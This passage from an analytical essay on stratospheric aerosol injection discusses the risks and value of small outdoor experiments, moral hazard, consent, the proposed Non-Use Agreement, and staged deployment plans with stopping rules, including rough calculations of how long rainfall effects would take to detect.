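The physical risk of a process experiment is the easiest part of the dispute to settle. If cooling is proportional to dose, releasing 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year into the stratosphere would cool the planet by about a millionth of a degree. Industry emits that much about every four seconds, though the comparison isn't exact because industrial emissions stay lower in the air. SCoPEx would have released about 2 kilograms of a material common in rocks and shells.

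This reassurance depends on the size of the experiment. If the Great Barrier Reef team gets permission for its largest trial, it will spray for six to eight hours a day over an area of up to 100 km², for a total of roughly 200 to 340 hours. A trial of that size is still local and temporary, but somebody needs to check its effects on marine life and nearby weather. ARIA requires an independent assessment before each outdoor experiment and says the effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

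People may also be harmed by worrying about an experiment, even when it can't physically reach them. In February 2026, somebody waiting to see an asthma specialist complained to ARIA that their symptoms seemed to get much worse when they believed geoengineering was taking place overhead, and that this had badly affected their mental health. ARIA replied that none of its outdoor experiments had yet taken place in the UK. A safety assessment couldn't have prevented this distress because there was no experiment to assess. Researchers who release material outdoors can expect similar complaints, and a well-publicised schedule would at least let people check whether a release took place when they felt ill.

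### Whether small experiments answer the important questions

Critics say that even a harmless experiment is not worth the trouble if it cannot show what SAI would do to rainfall, ecosystems or politics. They are largely right that small experiments cannot provide direct evidence of these effects. Measurements from a flight through a plume cannot show how SAI would change a monsoon, and natural variation would hide the effect of even much larger releases.

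Supporters reply that the models used to predict the monsoon differ on processes that researchers can observe in a plume, such as how droplets grow. *Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening* similarly argues that well-designed studies with controlled releases would make assessments of cloud brightening more robust. But learning exactly how sulfate droplets grow would leave most of the models' other differences over regional rainfall unresolved.

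None of ARIA's five outdoor experiments would measure how sulfate droplets grow. The agency's own rules may prohibit such a test, because they require effects to "dissipate within 24 hours". Some droplets from a 10-tonne release would stay up for a year or more, so the test would not clearly meet that requirement, even though the droplets would soon be far too spread out to matter. ARIA is instead paying £445,000 for a computer study at Cornell University of the smallest SAI experiment that would substantially reduce the uncertainty about particles. Doug MacMartin, who leads the Cornell study, also led the 2011 study of testability, under his earlier surname, MacMynowski.

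Estimates of that minimum differ enormously. Reflective plans flights of about 10 tonnes, while Spector told Heatmap that the smallest useful experiment with sulfates would need a million tonnes because the air already contains so much sulfate. Spector's figure might make sense for a haze that has spread around the world, but it is a poor guide to a fresh plume, where the concentration is much higher and an aircraft can measure the droplets directly. Stardust also has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, since it is developing an alternative to sulfates. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), by Kushnir, Spector and two others, argues that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision would need.

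Another argument for research is that somebody may use SAI whether or not scientists understand it. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, writes in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (2026) that current policies would lead to at least 2.8 °C of warming, and fears that if good evidence is lacking, somebody might deploy cooling technology without proper public scrutiny. Trish Lavery, who led ARIA-funded work on future scenarios, says in ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) that even a country that never wants geoengineering might want to know "what it means if it's done to you".

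That is a strong argument for modelling and for monitoring the stratosphere, but a weaker one for releasing anything. ARIA is also funding balloons that could detect another country's particles, and these would be useful even if every outdoor release were illegal. An outdoor release is justified only if it can provide information that monitoring, volcanoes and laboratories cannot.

### Momentum towards deployment

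Many opponents of small experiments worry mainly about the experiments that would follow. Each successful test trains engineers, attracts money and makes the idea seem more normal. The Alameda documents give this worry some support, since the researchers were already seeking money for much larger tests. Stardust gives it more support, because its investors will presumably want a return, and Keith, who supports research on SAI, told Heatmap that companies tend to exaggerate benefits and understate risks. He thinks sulfates are already cheap enough and that the field needs "better confidence and trust and better bounding of the unknown unknowns".

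The calculation in the previous section, which compared the risk of catastrophe with and without a trial, assumed that the trial does not make deployment more likely. Suppose instead that it raises the probability of deployment from d to d + m, and that its own physical risk is negligible. If h is the probability of a hidden catastrophic effect and q is the trial's power to detect it in time, the trial reduces the total risk only if

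(d + m) × h × (1 − q) < d × h

which simplifies to

m < d × q / (1 − q)

If d is 50% and q is 2%, m must be below about 1 percentage point. A process experiment that reveals very little would therefore increase the risk if it raised the chance of deployment from 50% to 52%. A trial with 80% power would reduce the risk even if it made deployment certain. So momentum matters most for the small, physically harmless experiments that researchers find easiest to defend. But the formula includes only the danger of a hidden harm. Anyone who expects SAI to save many lives if it works would accept more momentum, and might even welcome it.

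Nobody knows how large m is, or even whether it is positive. Research can also lead people to abandon an idea. The Arctic Ice Project studied spreading tiny glass spheres over sea ice to reflect sunlight, and stopped its research amid concerns about the environment and deployment. After LOHAFEX's disappointing result, no research institution ran another open-ocean iron-fertilisation experiment for at least ten years, although legal restrictions probably contributed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to ARIA’s announcement on research projects*, Pete Irvine, a climate scientist and co-founder of SRM360, defends ARIA's approach as "measured, staged" and says people should not see it as a rush to deploy.

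Stopping public experiments may not do much to slow the development of geoengineering. Harvard abandoned SCoPEx in 2024, and Stardust raised $60 million the next year. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, a US campaign group, told SRM360 that private companies were left to shape the field because the federal government had failed to invest in research. An enforced ban on all outdoor work would address that, but a campaign that stops only university experiments would leave the field to companies that publish less.

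The field is growing. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The organisers, from the philanthropic programme Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), wrote beforehand in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026) that they hoped participants would agree on shared priorities for the coming years. Staff who attended from DSG, a non-profit that works on the governance of solar geoengineering, describe momentum that was "both promising and concerning" in DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*. They also report that some participants pushed for faster research with fewer constraints.

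### Effects on emission cuts

If people think that technology will cool the planet, they may make less effort to cut emissions. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, says in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that people have typically seen geoengineering this way and that the subject was taboo for a long time. Researchers usually call this problem moral hazard, by analogy with insured people who take less care.

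Experiments with members of the public have found that the prospect of geoengineering weakens people's efforts against climate change less than many feared. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) studied more than 650 people in Germany, telling some of them about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) before giving everyone a chance to buy carbon offsets. Those told about SAI bought more. One explanation is that the proposal alarmed them, because they inferred that climate change must be serious if scientists were considering something so drastic. In an economic game run by Talbot Andrews and colleagues (2022), players kept contributing to a shared effort against a simulated climate disaster even when another player used geoengineering. The players who decided whether to use it had wrongly expected the others to contribute less.

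How people present geoengineering can also affect support for cutting emissions. In a US experiment, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that this support fell when they presented geoengineering as a major solution, because people worried less about climate change. It also fell when they presented geoengineering as disastrous. Presenting it as a partial solution did less to reduce support. These results give researchers a reason to follow Gruener, who says that work on SAI should add to spending on emission cuts, not displace it. They are also a reason to worry about companies that promise to stop global warming.

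These studies observed ordinary people, mostly for a few minutes. Governments and oil companies have more to gain from delay. In 1997, weeks before the Kyoto climate conference, the physicist Edward Teller wrote in the Wall Street Journal that technology offered a more realistic answer to global warming than politicians and activists were considering. According to Heatmap, he estimated that blocking 1% of sunlight would cost $100 million to $1 billion a year. Surveys of the public cannot measure how much such arguments influence energy ministers.

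Teller made his case without any outdoor experiment, though. People who want an excuse not to cut emissions can still point to geoengineering now that SCoPEx is cancelled, and an experiment that found an unexpected problem might take that excuse away. The relevant question for a process experiment is how much it adds to the existing moral hazard.

Even a real effect on emissions might be small compared with the stakes. World carbon dioxide emissions are about 40 billion tonnes a year. If interest in SAI raised them by 5% for 50 years, that would add 100 billion tonnes, or a little under 0.05 °C of warming. The warming would last for centuries, so the harm would be serious, but one experiment would be responsible for only part of it. If SAI led governments to abandon emission cuts altogether, the harm would be many times larger.

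### Consent

The people of Alameda could reasonably complain that nobody had asked them about an experiment in their city. That kind of objection has a fairly clear remedy. ARIA requires researchers to meet local people, publish an assessment of the risks and let residents help design the experiment. An independent committee then reviews the plan. ARIA's *Community engagement* says the committee can recommend refusing funding if the researchers have not engaged properly with the community.

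ARIA's Oversight Committee cannot veto an experiment. When it supported the sea-ice trial, it asked for confirmation that the project had respected Indigenous rights and for continued engagement with local communities (Oversight Committee, 2025). The agency's chief executive replied that the final decision on funding was his (ARIA, 2025). The committee may criticise that decision in public, which gives it some influence. A local community's refusal carries less formal weight than the word "consent" suggests.

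No local process can provide consent to deployment, which would affect everyone. The Saami objected to a balloon flight that would release nothing, so safer particles would not have met their objection. They wanted a say in whether the technology should exist. A defender of SCoPEx could reply that nobody needs the world's permission to release 2 kg of chalk, and that people routinely do far more to the atmosphere without asking. That answers an objection about exposure well, but it does not address who should decide the direction of a research programme.

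Evidence about what the rest of the world wants is mixed. Chad Baum and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries and found more support for climate intervention technologies in the Global South than in the Global North. But in 2023, African environment ministers called for an international mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering. Most survey respondents know little about the subject, and ministers may not represent their publics, so neither the survey nor the ministers' call amounts to consent or refusal.

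The Reykjavik summit showed how hard it is to include the people with the most at stake. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* offered travel money to Indigenous, youth and Global South leaders, but according to DSG, people from the Global South and vulnerable communities were a small share of attendees. At a separate meeting in Reykjavik, people asked DSG how Arctic communities could influence decisions before research plans were under way. ARIA's process begins after a team has its grant, so communities get a say in how and where an experiment happens, but much less say in whether anyone should study the method.

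### The Non-Use Agreement

The broadest opposition to outdoor experiments comes from the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which began in January 2022 with an open letter that hundreds of academics have signed. They want governments to commit themselves to:

- prohibiting their funding agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering technology
- banning outdoor experiments in areas under their control
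- refusing patents on the technology
- refusing to deploy it, even if others have developed it
- opposing its adoption as a policy option in international institutions

The funding ban proposed in the letter targets the development of technology, and the signatories say the agreement would not prohibit climate or atmospheric research as such. Heatmap's summary of the letter as calling for an end to public funding for scientific research in the field is therefore somewhat too broad. Computer studies of SAI's risks could continue, though it would be hard to separate research from development. Supporters of ARIA's study of the minimum size of an SAI experiment see it as a risk assessment, but opponents could see it as development.

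The letter gives three reasons: the risks are poorly understood and can never be fully known, hope in the technology could weaken commitments to cut emissions, and the world has no fair and effective way to control it. Only the first concerns something an experiment could measure, but there the signatories object to planetary deployment, not to the physical effects of a small plume, so proving that 2 kg of chalk is harmless would not answer their objection.

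Recent evidence supports their doubts about international control. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and her colleagues ran three simulated crises for ARIA, in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors. The participants could not agree on a framework for governing SAI in any of the three. Those playing governments used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home, and often ignored the scientists.

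Three role-playing exercises are limited evidence about real governments, but they do raise a problem for the proposed non-use agreement. Governments would have to agree on the same line between research and deployment, and then detect anyone who crossed it. If the agreement bound only the countries that already opposed SAI, it would stop their experiments and leave them less able to judge what another country was doing.

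## Staged rollout with stopping rules

A government that wanted to use SAI could raise the dose in steps and decide after each one whether to raise it again, hold it steady or stop. Several groups have drawn up such plans. Their reasoning resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument in the 1940s that people who cannot foresee the consequences of a reform should make small changes and learn from them.

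### Popper's piecemeal engineer

Popper contrasted two ways of reforming a society. A "utopian" engineer rebuilds all of it to a blueprint, while a "piecemeal" engineer changes one institution at a time to deal with a specific problem, such as unemployment, adjusting as the results come in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that sweeping reforms have so many unforeseen effects that their planners end up improvising, without knowing which change caused which effect. Piecemeal engineers make mistakes too, but they can trace and correct them. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Popper describes such an engineer as "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

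A staged rollout works well if effects appear soon after a change and people can tell what caused them. Suppose a city raises the fare on one bus route. Within weeks it can see whether passengers have left, compare the route with others, and put the fare back. If passengers took ten years to leave, and fares had gone up everywhere at once, the city would learn much less from starting with a small increase.

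SAI is more like the second case. Its effects on rainfall might take decades to detect, and no region would go untreated. Popper thought long-range forecasts succeed only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary and recurrent", such as the solar system. Nobody can isolate part of the atmosphere, and rising greenhouse gases would keep changing the climate throughout a programme.

It can also be hard to tell whether piecemeal or utopian engineering is under way. When Popper wrote his main political works, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though they now look like a textbook case of utopian planning. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, finds the distinction hard to maintain for a different reason. Popper's scientific method helps people choose means, but politics also involves choosing ends, and the method does not explain how to do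 that rationally. A staged SAI programme would have the same gap. Monitoring might show that a certain dose cools the planet by 0.5 °C and makes one country drier and another wetter, but it could not show whether that was a success.

### Scalable and reversible

Blackstock and colleagues listed five aims for any system that reflects sunlight. The system should reliably produce the intended effects, have few foreseeable side effects and leave little room for unforeseen ones. They doubted any system would fully achieve these three, so they added two safeguards. Operators should be able to test the system below full scale and build it up gradually, and its effects on the climate should be reversible, ideally within a few years.

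They thought modest field experiments could teach researchers a lot about engineering. A release lasting much less than a year and using much less than 100,000 tonnes of sulfur could show whether the equipment works, how particles spread, and how much sunlight they reflect under a clear sky. Other questions could be answered only during deployment. Attributing some effects might take years or decades of steady, planet-wide intervention, and by then the climate might already be committed to a much larger delayed change.

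Blackstock and colleagues also criticised the US National Academy of Sciences' 1992 suggestion for choosing the size of a step, which was to keep interventions within the range of natural events such as eruptions. Besides the difference between brief and sustained forcing, they pointed out that greenhouse gases have changed the climate since those events, so the same event might have different effects today.

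### Phases borrowed from medicine

The most detailed current plan is Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, published in September 2026. It consists of 45 research activities in phases modelled on clinical trials:

| Phase | Main question | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | What can existing evidence tell us? | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| 1 | Do droplets form and grow as models predict? | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
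| 2 | Do they spread around the world as models predict? | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| 3 | Do the effects of cooling match predictions? | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

Gruener thinks it would take at least ten years and $370 million to reach a well-informed decision about whether to start cooling the planet, based on the lower figures for the first three phases. The upper figures add up to 22 years and nearly $1.4 billion.

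Phase 1 would release about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in total. Reflective estimates that it would remove about 25% of the uncertainty in how much each tonne cools the planet, and that about two-thirds of it would be gone by the end of Phase 2. A planner who wanted 1 °C of cooling would now expect to need 6 to 14 million tonnes a year. If the models' range for the cooling per tonne shrank evenly around its midpoint, the estimate would narrow to 6 to 12 million tonnes after Phase 1 and 7 to 10 million after Phase 2. The narrower range would greatly help planners order aircraft and predict ozone loss and other effects that depend on the amount of sulfate.

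There is a gate before Phase 2 and another before Phase 3. According to Gruener, reviewers at each gate would ask whether projections had become meaningfully more certain, and whether they pointed to any use of SAI that would reduce climate risks. They would also ask whether the next phase would resolve uncertainties that still mattered, and whether the systems were in place to run it responsibly. If any answer was no, researchers would have to repeat the work or stop. Reflective wants independent stakeholders to agree on the criteria before the next phase begins, and does not want to judge the results itself.

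The gates are demanding, but they come before the part of the programme that could reveal most of the effects on climate. Reflective's plan includes three- to five-year studies of the monsoon, ice sheets and Atlantic currents, but the outdoor experiments in Phases 1 and 2 are designed to measure particles and how they move. Reviewers at the last gate would still depend on models to predict how rainfall responds to SAI.

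### A system that operators can adjust

Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, put more weight on being able to change course than on predicting the climate. They work for Stardust, which hopes to supply a system for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). They accept that laboratory work and small experiments cannot determine how SAI would affect the climate, and that natural variability may hide its effects early in a deployment.

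The proposed rollout is gradual. In a first pilot, with a forcing well below 0.3 W/m², operators would measure the particles and calculate the forcing from them to within about 10%. In a second pilot, at about 0.3 W/m², satellites would also measure the change in the planet's energy balance directly. Operators would be able to change the pattern of forcing significantly within a month. If they stopped, the forcing would have to fall to about 37% of its starting value within a year and become negligible after about five years. They would also need to be able to phase out the programme over several years to avoid termination shock.

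A month is enough time to add particles, but not to remove them. An operator who had released too much in one hemisphere could try to restore the balance by releasing more in the other, but that would increase the total dose.

Waxman and colleagues present this control as protection against "unknown unknowns". The idea has some merit, since a doctor can stop a drug without knowing why it makes a patient ill. But somebody has to notice the illness and suspect the drug first. With SAI, noticing harm and linking it to the intervention may be the difficult part.

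The three plans differ in their details, but they leave similar questions open:

| Plan | Stage | What it would clarify | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 study | Laboratory work and models | Particle chemistry, plausible side effects | Whether the models are right |
| | Field experiments | Equipment, spread of particles, reflected sunlight | Most regional, ecological and delayed effects |
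| Reflective | Phase 0 | What existing evidence can settle | Droplet growth in the real stratosphere |
| | Phase 1 | Droplet growth | Global spread, response of the climate |
| | Phase 2 | Global spread, most of the cooling per tonne | Rainfall, ecosystems, slow changes |
| Stardust | Laboratory and small field tests | Toxicity, reactions with other gases | Response of the climate |
| | Pilot well below 0.3 W/m² | Spread of particles, calculated forcing | Response of the climate |
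| | Pilot at about 0.3 W/m² | Measured forcing | Rainfall, ecosystems, slow changes |

Any uncertainty that remains after a plan's last stage carries over into deployment. In all three cases, that includes uncertainty about regional rainfall, one of the effects people worry about most.

### How far a ramp goes before anyone can see its effect

A rough illustration shows how strong a programme might become in the meantime. It is not a published estimate. Suppose that operators raise the forcing by r W/m² every year, so that it reaches r × t in year t. Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio of one year at 1 W/m², which was 0.27 for Indian rainfall in the 2011 study of testability. Later years reveal more than earlier ones because the forcing is stronger. After N years, the combined signal-to-noise ratio is

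s × r × √(1² + 2² + … + N²) ≈ s × r × √(N³/3)

Setting this equal to 1.65, the ratio for a 50% chance of detection, and solving for N gives

N = (1.65√3 / (s × r))^(2/3)

With r = 0.1, N is about 22 years. By then the forcing would be 2.2 W/m², about 60% of the amount needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Reaching a 90% chance of detection would take about 33 years, and the forcing would then be 3.3 W/m².

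A slower ramp helps less than one might hope:

| Increase in forcing each year | Years to a 50% chance of detection | Forcing by then |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 W/m² | 22 | 2.2 W/m² |
| 0.05 W/m² | 36 | 1.8 W/m² |
| 0.0125 W/m² | 89 | 1.1 W/m² |

Operators could expect to detect the effect at half the forcing only if they increased the forcing eight times more slowly and waited four times as long.

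The calculation assumes that each year's rainfall is independent of the last, researchers know the old average exactly, and they can subtract the effects of greenhouse gases perfectly. In practice, detection from rainfall alone would probably take longer. Looking for a pattern across many regions and variables would help, but even Petchetti and Visioni needed most of the ten-year ramp in their simulations, or longer, to identify an injection strategy.

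By the time the forcing reached 2.2 W/m², SAI would be providing roughly 1.1 °C of cooling, which would take about 55 years to phase out at Parker and Irvine's rate. Around year 8, the cooling would pass 0.4 °C, their limit for switching SAI off without a phase-out. The test would have about a 10% chance of having detected the effect on Indian rainfall by then. Since it gives a false alarm 5% of the time even if SAI doesn't affect the rain, it would be nearly useless while stopping was still easy.

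If operators started at 2.2 W/m² and stayed there instead of ramping up, they would have the same chance of detecting the effect after only seven or eight years. The ramp takes three times as long at half the average strength, so people would receive one and a half times the total dose before the effect was detected. For a harm proportional to the total dose, the ramp would be worse. But starting at 2.2 W/m² would be reckless if there might be a threshold at 1.5 W/m², or if rainfall might respond far more strongly than expected.

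### What a stopping rule needs

Operators need to state in advance what they expect, what result would count against that expectation, and what they would do if they saw it. A promise to stop "if something goes wrong" is not a stopping rule, because operators who believe in a programme can explain away almost any bad result, as the researchers on Project Stormfury did when seeded hurricanes failed to weaken.

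The predictions should cover side effects as well as cooling, and give ranges. An operator might predict, for example, that the lower stratosphere over the tropics will warm by 0.3 to 0.6 °C in the first five years, and promise to hold the dose steady if it warms by more. Researchers also need to know what was normal before the programme began. Blackstock and colleagues warn that this may take years or decades of measurements for some variables, particularly in ecosystems. The instruments for those variables would need to be funded years before the first flight.

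A stopping rule also needs a specified false-alarm rate. Suppose reviewers test one harmless effect every year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If they test ten such effects a year over the same period, a false alarm is almost certain. They might then stop a programme that was doing no harm or, more likely, learn to ignore the alarms.

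Petchetti and Visioni offer a good model for this, although they were identifying injection strategies, not harms. They shuffled the labels on their simulations 10,000 times to see how well a classifier could do by chance. They then set a threshold that only 20% of the shuffled cases exceeded in any year, and required the real classifier to pass it two years in a row. Runs that long appeared in no more than 5% of the shuffled cases. When they used only rainfall over the North Pacific, the classifier passed the threshold but never in two consecutive years, so they did not count it as a detection.

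In the example with one effect and a 5% test, waiting for a second consecutive bad year would cut the chance of a false alarm over 20 years from 64% to under 5%. But if a real harm had a 50% chance of triggering the test each year, the average wait for an alarm would rise from two years to six. Reviewers might accept that delay for a reversible loss of rain but not for an ice sheet close to collapse. Dry years also tend to come in runs, so two in a row are weaker evidence of harm than they would be if each year were independent.

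Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. Waxman and colleagues propose that SAI should change the temperature of the tropical lower stratosphere by no more than 1.5 °C. This limit would be a good trigger for stopping because the temperature there responds within weeks, and they want instruments that can detect changes of less than 1 °C. They also propose limiting the change in the ozone layer's average thickness to 1 Dobson unit, or about 0.3%. That limit would be harder to enforce because the thickness naturally varies by more than 3 units from year to year, and current measurements of its trend are uncertain by about 1 unit per decade. An operator could exceed the limit for years before anyone was sure, or could appear to exceed it while complying.

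Waxman and colleagues do not specify how confident anyone should be that a system meets such limits, or how to verify that it does, though they say a complete set of safety requirements would need both. Until someone supplies them, the limits are more engineering targets than stopping rules.

### Someone able to stop

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Blackstock and colleagues thought operators would need to make some decisions in much less than a year, especially early on, and that many international bodies would struggle to work so fast. They also warned that a country that felt harmed might not wait for a decision and could release short-lived greenhouse gases to cancel the cooling, with possibly disastrous results.

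In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), from Stardust and Columbia University, suggest that governments rehearse enforcing limits before any release large enough to affect the climate detectably. One participant would deliberately exceed its agreed forcing by an amount announced in advance, and the others would have to detect the excess, trace it and respond. This is a sensible way to test whether the people in charge can enforce a limit. The paper also proposes putting the measurements in a public database that outsiders can check. Popper would probably have approved, since he thought planners who suppress criticism lose the feedback they need to correct their mistakes.

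But the rehearsal tests for only one kind of failure. Yahav and colleagues want to judge operators by the forcing they produce, because instruments can measure it and nobody has to argue about what caused a particular drought. Forcing is a good measure of whether an operator has followed instructions, but a country's monsoon could fail even if the operator stayed within the agreed limits. Governments would need a separate rule for deciding that the instructions were wrong.

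They would also have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it usually would be. Reflective's gates stop the programme unless reviewers find good reasons to continue, whereas a ramp could instead continue unless somebody demonstrates harm. In the Indian example, the choice of rule would be decisive in year 8, when there would be only about a 10% chance of an alarm even if the effect was real. Reflective's last gate comes before the cooling starts, so a government that wanted the stricter rule during the ramp would have to add its own gates.

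### Is a monitored ramp enough?

A ramp can still be sensible even if researchers cannot measure every effect, provided that they would notice a disaster early. They would probably detect larger unexpected harms sooner. Suppose models predict that full deployment would cut Indian rainfall by 4%, but the true figure is 12%. On the ramp of 0.1 W/m² a year, researchers would have an even chance of detecting the loss after about 11 years, compared with 22 if the models were right. By then India would have lost about 3.5% of its rain.

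Researchers would discover some other mistakes even sooner. Instruments would detect oversized droplets or too much stratospheric warming within months or a few years, and operators could then change the dose or the latitude even if they did not understand the cause. Greenhouse gases are also changing the climate in untested ways. Nobody releases them in stages separated by gates, and stopping emissions would not remove most of their effect within five years. A government that waited for certainty about rainfall would never start, however dangerous the warming became.

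This case is convincing for harms that appear quickly and grow roughly in proportion to the dose. It is much weaker for a forest that declines over 40 years or a current that collapses at a threshold, because seeing no harm during the ramp would be little evidence against either. The comparison with warming supports deploying SAI despite the uncertainty, but it does not show that the ramp would resolve the uncertainty first.

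### Deployment under another name

Critics can point out that the stage Reflective calls "monitored cooling" is close to what Blackstock and colleagues called "monitored deployment" in 2009. The 2009 study distinguished experiments from deployment largely by purpose, with experiments mainly for learning and deployment mainly for cooling. But the droplets would behave the same way in either case, and everyone on Earth would live under them.

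Yahav and colleagues call their fourth and last phase "Large-scale testing or pilot ramp-up". They want the operator to have a charter, staff, money and the ability to buy equipment by the time this phase begins. They say deployment is premature, and they want governments or international bodies to lead the phase. But an organisation ready to run SAI for decades would be an odd choice for an experiment that might end after three years.

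The critics are right that the important decision comes before the ramp begins. A government should expect to reach a substantial dose before it learns much about regional rainfall, so it needs nearly as much evidence to start as it would need for deployment, even if it calls the first decade a test. Once it has that evidence, increasing the dose slowly with published predictions is still safer than starting at full strength, at least against thresholds and large surprises.

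Operators could make the ramp more like a real test by fixing a maximum dose and an end date. Suppose they stopped raising the forcing at 0.8 W/m², in year 8, so that they could still switch SAI off safely. By the same rough calculation, they would have to hold it there until about year 64 to have an even chance of detecting the predicted effect on Indian rainfall.
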